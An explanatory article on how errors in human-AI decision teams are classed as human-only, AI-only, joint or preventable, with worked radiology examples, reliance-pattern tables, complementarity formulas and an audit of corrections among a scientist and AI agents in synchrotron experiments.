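# Human-only, AI-only, joint and preventable errors in human-AI teams

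## Human-AI teams and the origin of the error categories

In research on decision-making, a human-AI team is a person and an AI system that work on the same case, with the AI giving advice and the person making the decision. The team's errors are classed as human-only, AI-only or joint, depending on whether they start with the person, the AI or both. A fourth category, preventable errors, covers those the person would have avoided with a better understanding of how the AI behaves. These categories are useful because a team's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what needs fixing. For example, a hospital whose radiologists ignore good advice has a different problem from one whose radiologists and software miss the same tumours.

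When a radiologist reads a chest scan with the help of software that looks for tumours, the scan is the case. It has a correct answer, which a biopsy may establish weeks later. The software gives a verdict, perhaps with a confidence score, and the radiologist studies the image and writes the report. Her report is the team decision, and she is responsible for it. The radiologist and the software also each have an unassisted answer, which is the answer they would give without seeing the other's.

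*Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a University of Washington doctoral dissertation, treats this arrangement as the simplest kind of human-AI teamwork. Its examples include software that helps doctors plan care by predicting which patients will return to hospital, and software that helps judges decide on bail by estimating the risk of reoffending. The usual reasons for keeping a person involved are that the pair may do better than either member alone and that law or ethics rules out full automation in some fields.

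Bansal also reduces the person's choice to a form simple enough to calculate with. The radiologist can accept the advice at once, or she can solve the case herself, at a cost λ in time and effort. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Working alone, she is right with probability a. Suppose the AI's confidence c is well calibrated, so that the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80%. Accepting then has an expected value of c − β(1 − c), and solving has an expected value of a − β(1 − a) − λ. Accepting is the better choice whenever

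c > a − λ/(1 + β).

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the threshold is 0.55 for a person who is right 80% of the time, 0.65 for one who is right 90% of the time and 0.75 for one who never errs. A larger penalty for mistakes, β, raises the threshold. For the person who never errs, it is above 0.9 when β is 5.

On these numbers, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time should accept advice that comes with 80% confidence, and one in five such pieces of advice will be wrong. She can therefore sign a wrong report even when she has judged the AI's reliability correctly, so a wrong team decision is not in itself evidence that anyone misunderstood the AI. Bansal acknowledges that the model is a simplification, since people usually combine the AI's advice with their own evidence, and their understanding of the AI changes as they work with it.

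Whether a person paired with an AI counts as a "team" is an open question. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to determine which features of human teams carry over to teams with an AI member, or when a tool becomes a teammate. This matters little for sorting errors, which requires only two answers and one decision. The division of labour matters more. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes levels of automation, which are ways of dividing a task between person and machine. At the higher levels, the AI carries out whole functions and the person at most watches. Teams can also be larger. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with several AI agents, and the records showed who introduced, caught and fixed each error. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two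 participants. Errors are hard to attribute in a team like that, which is a good reason to begin with two partners and one decision.

### Why the total number of errors is not enough

In a 2016 test on detecting metastatic cancer, a human and an AI together had an error rate about 85% lower than that of the best human doctor. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and Bansal's doctoral adviser, described the test to the science writer Bennie Mols. The figure compares the team only with the doctor, and it does not show how the gain came about. The AI may have caught the doctor's oversights, or the doctor may have followed an AI that was better at the task.

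Results like this are uncommon. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues as clear evidence that researchers still struggle to achieve complementarity, meaning a team more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) attributes many failures to misplaced reliance, in which people rely on the AI when it is wrong and neglect it when it would help. Lee criticizes evaluations for still concentrating on the model's accuracy, which doesn't measure either habit.

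It also matters whether the human and the AI make the same errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments in which people judged beer and book reviews and answered law school admission test questions, all with advice from an AI. The AI's errors correlated much more strongly with human errors on the book reviews than on the other two tasks, and the gains from AI assistance were smaller there. Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the reasoning behind the result is hard to dispute, since a partner can correct only the mistakes it does not share.

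### The figure in Weld and Bansal

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), a survey of methods for making AI systems understandable, contains the picture closest to the four categories. A dashed blue outline encloses the mistakes that humans can make, and a smaller red shape that partly overlaps it represents the AI's mistakes. The part of the red shape outside the blue outline is grey and represents AI-specific errors, Weld and Bansal's term for mistakes that a human would never make.

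Weld and Bansal used the figure to argue that an AI can reduce the total number of errors and still create new kinds of error and new areas of liability. They list seven reasons for wanting an intelligible AI (roughly, one whose user can predict how a change in the input would change the output), and the figure belongs to the last, legal imperatives. Their example is the self-driving car. Suppose human drivers cause 100 accidents over some distance and the car causes 40, five of them in situations that no human driver would have misjudged. There are 60 fewer accidents, but those five are of a new kind, with no settled practice for deciding who should pay. To assess liability, an auditor has to understand why the model acted as it did.

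The survey opens with a case of such alien behaviour. An image recogniser correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but labels it a gibbon after a tiny change to the image. No human would make this mistake, because the change is too small for a person to notice.

The figure is a sketch and is not based on measurements. The blue outline covers every mistake that humans can make, which is far more than any one radiologist makes, while the red shape covers the AI's mistakes. The difference in size illustrates the claim that the AI errs less often, but it is not evidence for that claim.

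Reading the four categories off the drawing also risks confusing AI-specific errors with AI-only errors. An AI-specific error is a kind of mistake no human would make, while an AI-only error is a case that the AI gets wrong and its particular human partner gets right. If the software misses a faint nodule that half of all radiologists would also miss, the mistake is humanlike and belongs in the overlap of the two shapes. It is still an AI-only error if the radiologist on duty would have spotted the nodule unaided. The overlap therefore contains the AI's humanlike mistakes, which are not necessarily joint errors. Only the human partner's own answer to the same case can show whether she would also have made the mistake.

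Weld's lecture slides, *Challenges for Socially-Beneficial AI*, use the same division for a different purpose. One slide, headed "Era of Human-AI Teams", has three labels: human errors, AI errors and AI-specific errors. The division there supports a point about user control, and the slide links intelligibility to better teamwork without mentioning liability. It is unclear which use came first. Harvard CRCS's event listing, *Challenges for Socially-Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), records a talk by Weld under nearly the same title on February 27, 2017, but the slides are undated and may come from a later occasion. A court wants to know what kind of mistake the machine made, whereas a designer of teams wants to know whether the person working with the machine could have stopped it. The designer's concern leads to the idea of a preventable error.

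### The four categories in plain words

Suppose the scan shows a tumour. If the radiologist would have missed it on her own and the software finds it, the case is a human-only error. If the software misses it and she would have found it unaided, the case is an AI-only error. If both would have missed it, the case is a joint error. These labels depend on the two unassisted answers, so they can apply even when the team's final answer is right. For example, the radiologist may accept the software's correct finding, or she may identify a tumour that the software missed.

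A preventable error is a wrong team decision that would have been right had the human understood the AI well enough.

Errors are classed as human-only, AI-only or joint by who erred, and as preventable by what would have stopped them, so one error can have both descriptions. For example, if the software flags a real tumour and the radiologist dismisses the flag because she wrongly believes the software is poor at reading smokers' lungs, the error is human-only and preventable. If she accepts a false all-clear because nobody told her that the software does badly on images from an older scanner, the error is AI-only and also preventable. Joint errors are harder to prevent because neither partner has a correct answer. Knowing the AI's weakness may lead her to distrust its answer, but she would still have to look again and find what she had missed.

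The idea behind the preventable category predates the term. *Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017) describes Weld's example of a system that learns to recognise dogs from pictures of only brown and black dogs. It may then classify a white dog as not a dog, with high confidence. Weld calls such a case an "unknown unknown" because the system cannot detect that the case is beyond its competence, and so cannot signal that it needs help. A user who knew about the training pictures would immediately discount the result. Doctors rarely have this kind of knowledge about diagnostic software because they did not train it, and software that cannot explain its decisions cannot warn them. Weld proposed a second system that would analyse the first, find its blind spots and answer the doctor's questions about them.

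Not every explanation helps a doctor understand the AI better. In the later interview with Mols, Weld said that explanations tend to make people trust an AI whether it is right or wrong, which helps when the advice is good and can do harm when it is bad.

### A scheme with several sources

No known work sets out all four categories together. Weld and Bansal's figure and Weld's slides distinguish human, AI and AI-specific errors, but neither has a label for joint or preventable ones. Bansal's dissertation examines how people learn where an AI tends to fail, so it would be a natural place for such a scheme, but its list of figures contains no four-way division. The scheme is best regarded as a synthesis of three lines of work.

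Team-error research belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with each other. It examines how team members make mistakes and whether their colleagues notice and correct them. Engineering research on coincident failures examines how often components meant to back each other up fail on the same occasion. Research on AI-advised decisions compares what a person and an AI achieve together with what each achieves alone. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that teams often do best when both partners know how and when to complement one another.

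Industrial safety also offers a precedent for classifying an error by what would prevent it. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) describes two older classifications. Swain divided errors by what happened, into wrong or unnecessary actions and failures to act. Kletz had four types: slips, errors that better training or instructions would prevent, errors that stem from physical limitations, and errors that result from excessive mental demands. Kletz's training type resembles the preventable error, except that the radiologist lacks knowledge of her AI partner rather than instruction in the job.

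The same review notes that human error has no universal definition, and that one broad definition counts any significant departure from an expected standard of performance. Research on AI-advised decisions avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that every case has a correct answer. This assumption is reasonable for a scan followed by a biopsy, but much less so for a bail decision, because nobody can observe what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. Until someone chooses a standard for such cases, there is no error to assign to the human or the AI.

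## Defining human-only, AI-only, joint and preventable errors

Once a case has an accepted correct answer, its category depends on whether the human's unassisted answer is right and whether the AI's is. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each read the same 1,000 scans and answer "tumour" or "no tumour". The radiologist gets 200 scans wrong and the AI gets 150 wrong, including 90 that both get wrong. The cases then divide as follows.

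| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | no error: 740 | AI-only error: 60 |
| Human wrong | human-only error: 110 | joint error: 90 |

The two error rates alone are not enough to fill in this table. With 200 and 150 errors, the number of joint errors could be anywhere from 0 to 150. If the partners erred independently, they would share about 30 errors, but this pair shares three times that many.

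Researchers can sort errors into these categories only once they know the correct answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* makes the same point about measuring complementarity. On 170 scans the radiologist and the software disagree, so one of them must be wrong, but she can't tell from the disagreement which one it is. On the other 830 they agree, and nothing in the agreement distinguishes the 90 joint errors from the 740 correct readings.

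Someone also has to record the radiologist's answer before she sees the software's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have such an answer, because they need it to compare a team with the best possible combination of what the two partners know. Most experiments on reliance now collect it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 asked participants to decide first, then let them revise their decision after seeing the advice.

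### Eight outcomes of a case

After the radiologist sees the software's answer and signs her report, each of the four cells splits into right and wrong team decisions. Suppose she follows the software on 40 of the 60 scans where only the software is wrong, overrides it on 30 of the 110 where only she was initially wrong, and keeps her answer whenever the software agrees with it.

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) called such combinations of human judgement and AI support "reliance patterns". *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) names all eight patterns for decisions with two possible answers. These names appear in the fifth column of the table below, next to plainer descriptions.

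| Human | AI | Team | What happened | Name in Campagner and colleagues | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | shared right answer kept | beneficial reliance | 740 |
| right | right | wrong | shared right answer abandoned | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | AI-only error caught | beneficial self-reliance | 20 |
| right | wrong | wrong | AI-only error adopted (over-reliance) | detrimental over-reliance | 40 |
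| wrong | right | right | human-only error corrected | beneficial over-reliance | 80 |
| wrong | right | wrong | human-only error kept (under-reliance) | detrimental self-reliance | 30 |
| wrong | wrong | right | joint error escaped | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | joint error kept | detrimental reliance | 90 |

A team can be wrong even when both partners were right. For example, a radiologist sees a tumour and the software also detects it, but she reports that there is none. Campagner and colleagues associate this outcome with extreme aversion to algorithms, but it can have more ordinary causes. She may make a mistake when typing the report. The software may also give a right answer with a wrong explanation, a combination that Morrison and colleagues studied, according to Raees and Papangelis. If the software marks healthy tissue as the tumour, she may conclude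 that there is nothing to find.

A team can also be right when both partners were wrong. When there are only two possible answers, this requires the radiologist to reject the one that she and the software both gave. The software may report low confidence or mark a spot that she knows to be a rib, and either could prompt her to look again.

Many studies leave out both of these outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the human's first decision matches the AI's advice. That is correct when the radiologist keeps her answer, since she may have ignored the software. But when she changes an answer that the software had confirmed, the records show the change, and a study that excludes all cases of initial agreement discards it.

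Researchers also define "over-reliance" differently. Raees and Papangelis found that about ten of the 22 studies use a "traditional" definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice, whatever the human would have answered alone. By that definition the radiologist over-relies on 130 scans, the 40 AI-only errors she adopts and the 90 joint errors. Another ten studies use a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which counts only the 40 AI-only errors. For the same radiologist, one study could therefore report over-reliance on 87% of the scans the software got wrong, and another on 67% of the scans that the software got wrong but she would have read correctly alone. The narrower count is better for diagnosing a team's problems, because she would have made the other 90 errors without the software.

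The two remaining studies use the naming scheme in the table, which covers every row but includes some awkward names. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" describes a radiologist who replaces a wrong answer with the software's correct one, although most people would call that taking good advice.

If nobody recorded the radiologist's first answer, only the wider count is possible. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) examines this arrangement and distinguishes four outcomes: adhering to right advice, adhering to wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice. On the 1,000 scans, the totals would be 820, 130, 30 and 20, respectively. These totals would not separate the 40 errors that the software introduced from the 90 that the radiologist would have made anyway.

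### Opportunity, risk and oracle accuracy

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study of people and AI models judging such things as deception and unsafe plans, give formulas for what a team could gain. Let H be 1 when the human's unassisted answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let A be the same for the AI. Then

opportunity: Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0)

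risk: R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1)

oracle accuracy: O = 1 − Pr(H = 0, A = 0).

The opportunity is the share of AI-only errors, 6% of the scans, and the risk is the share of human-only errors, 11%. These names suit a system that uses the AI's answer by default and hands some cases to a human, who corrects the AI-only errors but replaces a right answer with a wrong one on the human-only errors. For a radiologist who starts from her own reading, the roles are reversed, and the software can help her on the 110 human-only errors.

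The oracle is an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever either partner has one. It fails only on joint errors, so its accuracy on the scans is 1 − 0.09, or 91%. The same figure comes from adding the opportunity to the AI's accuracy (85% + 6%) or the risk to the human's accuracy (80% + 11%). The oracle therefore beats the AI by Ω and the human by R, and its gain over the better of the two is the smaller amount:

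G = min{Ω, R}.

For the radiologist and the software, G is 6 percentage points. If she were also wrong on every case the software got wrong, Ω would be zero, and no way of choosing between their answers could be more accurate than the software alone.

The same arithmetic holds for the figures that Shi and colleagues collected. On 3,957 items, unassisted groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Sonnet 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Adding the risk to the groups' accuracy, or the opportunity to Sonnet's, gives the oracle's accuracy of 78.0%.

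A real team gets only part of the available gain, and it can be less accurate than the AI alone. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the AI-only errors that the human catches, minus the human-only errors that the human keeps. On the scans this comes to 850 + 20 − 30 = 840 right decisions. The team therefore makes 160 errors, which is fewer than the radiologist alone (200) but more than the software alone (150) or the oracle (90). Because the radiologist kept 30 human-only errors, she would have had to catch at least 31 of the 60 AI-only errors to do better than the software, and she caught 20.

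The oracle gives the highest accuracy a team can reach by choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. A team could in principle exceed 91% if it sometimes corrected joint errors.

### Preventable errors have no cell of their own

Placing an error in the tables requires knowing what the human and the AI each answered and what the team decided. Calling it preventable requires a claim about what the human would have decided with a better understanding of the AI. Two errors in the same row can therefore differ in whether they were preventable. If the radiologist knew that the software does badly on images from an older scanner, she could avoid accepting a false all-clear on one of those images, but this knowledge would not help her with a scan that looks just like the ones the software reads well.

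*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, uses a simpler counterfactual to define misuse as an error the human would have avoided by keeping her first opinion, and disuse as an error she could have avoided by following the machine. The radiologist has 40 cases of misuse and 30 of disuse, and in all 70 she would have been right if she had chosen the other available answer. An error is preventable only if a better understanding of the AI would also have led her to choose that answer.

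If understanding only helps her choose between the two answers, at most 70 of the 160 errors are preventable, because the other 90 are joint errors, in which both answers are wrong.

How many of the 70 errors are preventable depends on what counts as understanding the AI "well enough". At a minimum, the radiologist might know only that the software is right in 110 of the 170 disagreements. If all mistakes are equally serious, her best policy is then to accept its answer every time. This prevents the 30 errors of under-reliance, but it leaves the 40 errors of over-reliance and adds errors on the 20 scans where she had rightly overruled the software. Her total falls by only 10, from 160 to 150, although 30 errors were preventable. Counting preventable errors one at a time overstates the benefit of understanding the AI, because the same knowledge also changes decisions that were right.

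At the other extreme, if she knew which partner was right in every disagreement, her total would fall to 90. But that would mean knowing the diagnosis, which is far more than understanding the software.

Weld and Bansal's criterion of intelligibility lies between these extremes. They call a model intelligible if a user can predict how a change in the input would change the output. They prefer this to simulatability, a stricter test in which the user predicts the output itself. Anyone who can simulate a model can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold.

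Neither test guarantees a right decision, because understanding the AI prevents an error only when combined with knowledge of the task. A radiologist may correctly predict that the software would switch to "tumour" if the patient were ten years older, and still not know whether this patient has one. She needs medical knowledge to judge whether the software gives age too much weight.

The ceiling of 70 no longer holds if understanding the AI can lead the person to an answer that neither partner gave. If the radiologist knows that the software often misses nodules behind the heart, she may give its all-clear little weight, look again and find one that she had missed too. In principle, all 160 errors could be preventable in this way, although a second look is unlikely to succeed every time. A count of preventable errors is hard to interpret unless it comes with assumptions about what the person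 knows about the AI and whether she has time to reopen the case.

### Cases that strain the definitions

The scans had only two possible answers. When there are more, both partners can be wrong in different ways. Suppose the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia, the software diagnoses an old scar, and the patient has a tumour. This is a joint error, and choosing between the two answers cannot help. But the disagreement gives the radiologist a reason to investigate further, which a joint error on a yes-or-no question does not. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes that a team facing several options may settle on one that neither partner first proposed. It therefore makes sense to count joint errors with the same wrong answer separately from those with different ones.

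A team can escape joint error even more easily when the answers are numerical estimates, because averaging two wrong estimates can give the right one without any insight from either member. If a doctor predicts a hospital stay of four days, the AI predicts ten and the patient stays seven, both are wrong but their average is exactly right. The classification also depends on how much error is acceptable. With a tolerance of three days, both predictions count as right, so there is no joint error.

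An AI that gives different answers on different runs, as language models often do, has no single unassisted answer. The answer the person saw is the natural one to use when explaining a particular team decision, but when evaluating the system, it is better to run it several times. If the AI is right in three runs out of five and the human is wrong, the case can count as 0.6 of a human-only error and 0.4 of a joint error, and these fractions can be summed over many cases.

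The two conventions can give different results. Shi and colleagues compared AI-assisted people's answers with the model's standalone answers, not with the advice each person received. On two of their eight datasets, the standalone model could search the web but the assistant could not. A participant may therefore have followed wrong advice on an item that the study counts as correct for the AI.

Replacing the human with a committee changes the categories too. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. If one radiologist misses a tumour that her two colleagues and the software find, the error is human-only for her, but the committee has made no error. The unassisted answer should come from whoever will make the decision. A hospital where one radiologist reads each scan can learn little about its own errors from the majority vote of three.

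The committee must also stay the same size across comparisons. If each member independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote among three members is right 78% of the time, and one among seven is right 87% of the time. Shi and colleagues had this problem with FACTS, a set of factual questions. Leftover data gave the unassisted group more than seven responses per question, compared with about three for the assisted groups. The larger vote made unassisted people look better and reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the extra responses.

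The reference answers themselves may be wrong. Shi and colleagues admitted only datasets in which at least 90% of the reference answers were accurate, which is a reasonable standard but can still distort the error counts. Suppose the reference answer is wrong on a random 10% of the 1,000 scans. Of the 740 scans that both partners read correctly, 74 will look like joint errors, while nine real joint errors will look like correct readings. The apparent number of joint errors rises from 90 to 155. The numbers of human-only and AI-only errors hardly change, because a wrong reference answer turns one into the other. The inflation is worst when both partners are accurate, because they share more correct answers that can be miscounted. A team's apparent performance limit may therefore only reflect errors in the reference answers.

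Some items have a reference answer but no factually correct one. One dataset in the same study records which of two replies in a conversation people preferred, and the raters saw less of the conversation than the people whose preferences served as the answer key. A rater who "errs" on such an item may have different taste or less information.

### AI-specific and AI-only errors

Whether an AI's error is AI-only depends on the human it is paired with. If another radiologist replaces the first, the software still makes the same 150 errors, but 45 of them may now be AI-only and 105 joint. An AI-specific error is a kind of mistake that no human would make, so it remains AI-specific whichever radiologist uses the software.

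Whether AI-specific errors, which are errors of a kind no human would make, are always AI-only depends on what "kind" means. If it means giving a certain wrong answer to a certain case, then on a yes-or-no question every human gets that case right, and the error is AI-only whoever the partner is. This reading fits Weld and Bansal's figure. With more than two possible answers, though, an AI-specific error can be joint. Suppose the human partner of the software that mistook a panda for a gibbon takes the animal for a bear cub. The error is then joint because both partners are wrong, even though no human would have said "gibbon".

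"Kind" can also refer to the cause of a mistake. Suppose the software misses a tumour because of invisible noise in the scan, and the radiologist misses it because she is tired. The error is joint because both gave the same wrong answer, even though no human would have made it for the software's reason. The two-by-two table records only the answers, so it can't show why the software failed.

One recorded answer from the human partner is enough to establish an AI-only error, but no number of correct answers can prove that a human would never make the same mistake. If 30 radiologists all read a scan correctly, the error rate among radiologists in general could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 correct readings, that upper limit falls to about 1%. If even one radiologist misreads the scan, the wrong answer was not specific to the AI.

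## Attributing an error when human and AI worked on it together

The two-by-two table works when a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result. But when a programmer and a coding assistant write a program together, each suggestion builds on the ones before it. If the finished program has a fault, there are no separate human and AI versions to compare.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish three ways of involving a person in an AI's work. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In "endpoint action", the machine does its part and then the person produces the final answer. In "involved interaction", the two pass work back and forth, possibly many times. A route planner, for example, could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several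 to choose from, or work with the driver on everything from the departure time to the number of stops. The table suits endpoint action well, and the radiologist and her software are an example of it. In involved interaction, what the machine does next depends on the person's last reply, so neither has an unassisted answer.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* shows how much human and AI contributions can mix. In each of its three experimental sessions, 52% to 62% of the scientist's decisions adopted an AI agent's idea or relied on something an agent had established.

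To explain an error in joint work, an investigator has to go through the steps of that work and ask who introduced the error and who could have stopped it. Having the person and the AI each do the whole task alone would show which of them is better at it, but it would not explain the error, because each would have taken a different route alone and met different problems.

### Making an error and failing to correct it

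Kunihide Sasou and James Reason's *Team Errors* (1999) classifies errors made by human crews. An error is individual if one member makes it and shared if several members make it together. It is independent if the people who made it had correct information, and dependent if their information was wrong or incomplete. The team can recover only if someone detects the error, points it out and corrects it.

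*Collective Failure* (Bell and Kozlowski, 2011) describes accidents in human teams that fit each kind of failed recovery. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because nobody detected an error in time. One team supplied thruster data in English units, another read the figures as metric, and the spacecraft drifted off course during a journey of more than nine months. When a Southwest Airlines jet overran the runway at Burbank in 2000, both pilots knew the approach was wrong, but the first officer did not point it out because he believed the captain was already correcting it. On China Airlines Flight 140 in 1994, the first officer accidentally pressed a button that raises thrust to take-off level. The crew's attempts to correct the situation put the plane into a steep climb and it stalled, killing 264 people.

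An AI partner can fail at each of these steps too. It may not detect a wrong figure that the user has typed in. It may compute a low confidence score that the team never sees because its designers did not put it on the screen. It may also try to repair a program and break something else. The human partner, too, may see the AI do something odd and say nothing, assuming there is a reason for it. Bell and Kozlowski describe a similar case between people, in which a medical student saw a colleague insert a catheter without sterilising the site. She was new to the children's ward and assumed that its procedures were different, so she said nothing, and three days later the patient had an infection.

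The distinction between independent and dependent errors matters more in joint work than in the radiologist's case, because each partner relies on the other's output. Some evidence from human teams suggests that this produces shared errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses records of a large forecasting project. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than forecasters with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. The difference is modest, and teamwork may not have caused it, since people may not have been assigned to teams at random. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a mistake both partners make during joint work is one that both would have made alone.

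Bell and Kozlowski suggest that people who work separately and combine their results at the end find it hard to monitor one another, whereas people who work closely and understand each other's responsibilities have more chances to catch mistakes. Joint work therefore makes errors easier to notice, although it also gives them more ways to spread. Finding out which effect is stronger in a given team requires a record of who did what.

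### The audit of three X-ray experiments

The X-ray experiments left such a record. One scientist directed a team of AI agents at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-ray beams, to map how tiny particles had arranged themselves in thin films. A lead agent turned the scientist's requests into tasks. Four specialist agents operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. All the agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The work took more than 50 hours over three sessions, and the system kept every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents.

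The researchers then used an AI auditing system to trace the corrections in these transcripts. They defined a correction as a contribution showing that an earlier claim or action was wrong. Two separate passes searched the messages, and when only one found a correction, two of three further checks had to confirm it. The system next looked for the message containing the original error, the one in which someone first caught it and the one reporting the fix. Each link again needed the agreement of two out of three checks. The senders of the linked messages counted as having introduced, caught and fixed the error.

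The audit found 392 corrections, divided as follows.

| | Session 1: introduced | caught | Session 2: introduced | caught | Session 3: introduced | caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 5 | 17 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 26 |
| Lead agent | 53 | 41 | 73 | 66 | 64 | 69 |
| Specialist agents | 24 | 29 | 64 | 82 | 57 | 48 |
| No introducing message found | 5 | – | 16 | – | 15 | – |
| Total | 87 | 87 | 162 | 162 | 143 | 143 |

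Several participants were involved in 59–68% of corrections, and a single participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in another 7–13%. The remaining quarter to a third had one identified participant but lacked either an introducer or a separately credited fix. In 32–41% of all corrections, no fix was needed because someone only had to drop a mistaken belief, such as a wrong diagnosis of a fault.

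The high share of corrections with several participants mostly reflects AI agents correcting one another. Over the three sessions, the scientist introduced or caught the error in 76 of the 392 corrections, or 19%. In each session, 40% to 55% of the corrections involved at least two agents. An audit that treated "the AI" as one partner would have missed most of this activity.

The scientist's 21 errors were mostly slips, misreadings of the system's status and inaccurate estimates. They included naming the wrong data folder, giving a value off by a factor of ten, and saying the team had not yet collected any data when the files were already on disk. Agents caught 19 of the 21. The scientist caught 55 errors by others, often by judging whether the plots made scientific sense. In one case the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and in another the analysis had fitted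 orientations to data with no valid peaks. The audit credits the scientist with only one fix.

One correction shows how the two kinds of checking differ. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that this value was in the settings. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting had no effect, and the agent that chose positions had to repair the program. Checking the settings could not have revealed the problem, but anyone who compared the plot with the request could see it.

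The audit includes only errors that somebody corrected. It leaves out every error that both the scientist and the agents missed, so its numbers are not detection rates. If the scientist had made another 30 errors that nobody noticed, the agents' record would be 19 out of 51, not 19 out of 21. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for designers of AI products, uses the term "background errors" for cases in which the system is not working correctly but neither the user nor the system detects it. Users cannot report these errors, so the guide recommends a separate quality check to find them.

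How the researchers set up the agents also affected the counts. In the second session, the specialist agents caught far more of the others' errors than the scientist did (42% of all corrections against 8%). This was probably because the lead agent's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was only a fifth as large as in the other sessions. The system had to condense the lead agent's earlier conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in each of the other sessions, and the specialists corrected many of its statements about their own programs. In the log, these errors count as the lead agent's, but whoever chose the smaller window also contributed to them.

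#### How reliable the tracing is

The auditing system's two raters agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. But both raters were the same AI model with differently worded instructions, so they could easily share a misreading. Two human annotators agreed less, with a kappa of 0.47, when they labelled the main purpose of 60 messages as an idea, a decision, a correction and so on. The sample deliberately included difficult messages, and the researchers note that these labels matter less than the links between messages.

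To check the links, other raters judged each correction as a whole and accepted it only if every step was right, including who was credited with that step. A human annotator accepted 18 of the 21 corrections in a sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra accepted 84% and 79% of all 392 corrections, respectively. Among the corrections that both models accepted, 58–70% had several participants, almost the same range as before.

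The overall proportions therefore look sound, but a single attribution is much less certain. If another rater would reject one attribution in five or six, nobody should discipline an employee or withdraw a model based on only one. The audit was also easier than many investigations because someone in the transcript had already pointed out each error. When nobody has, the system must find the error as well as its source. The researchers note, citing Zhang and colleagues (2025), that automatically identifying the responsible agent and the faulty step remains difficult.

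The results also come from one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform, as the researchers acknowledge. Twenty-one errors by one person are weak evidence of the errors that scientists in general make when working with AI agents.

### Counterfactual attribution

A record of who introduced an error doesn't show whether the error affected the outcome, because another agent may have repaired it before the next measurement. To find the errors that did, an investigator can ask whether the outcome would have been right if one partner had acted differently.

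The investigator first determines what the right outcome would have been, then picks one action by the human or the AI and decides what that partner should have done instead. The investigator then works out how the rest of the task would have gone with that change. If the outcome would have been right, the original action was a cause of the failure. The same test applies to omissions, such as not checking a result.

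Suppose an agent enters the wrong distance between the sample and the detector, and the scientist approves the analysis without checking it. The result would have been right if the agent had entered the right distance or if the scientist had checked, so both are causes under the test. Because each of them could have prevented the whole failure, causal responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them, with 60% for one and 40% for the other.

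Now suppose the agent enters the wrong distance and the scientist separately names the wrong data folder. Correcting only one error would not have saved the result, because the other would still have ruined it. Someone who tests one action at a time would therefore conclude that neither partner caused the failure, even though they caused it together.

An error in shared work can be attributed by finding the smallest set of changes that would have produced the right outcome. When the scientist approves the agent's wrong distance, there are two such sets, each with one change, because either a correct entry by the agent or a check by the scientist would have been enough. When the distance and the folder are both wrong, there is only one set, and it contains both corrections. A designer could therefore prevent the first failure with a single reliable safeguard, but would need two repairs for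 the second.

#### What would have happened next

The hardest part of the test is working out how the other partner would have responded. If the agent had warned that the distance looked unusual, the scientist might have checked it or dismissed the warning. Holding the scientist's later actions fixed gives the wrong answer, because the purpose of a warning is to change them.

An investigator can sometimes test whether a faulty step by an AI agent caused the error. With a complete log, the investigator can restart the agent just before that step, correct it and let the agent continue. The agent may behave differently each time, so the test needs several runs. If the result is right in seven runs out of ten, the correction would probably, but not certainly, have prevented the error. The investigator can't rerun the scientist's part in the same way, because the scientist now knows the outcome.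 Physical experiments are also hard to repeat, because measuring a sample can alter it permanently.

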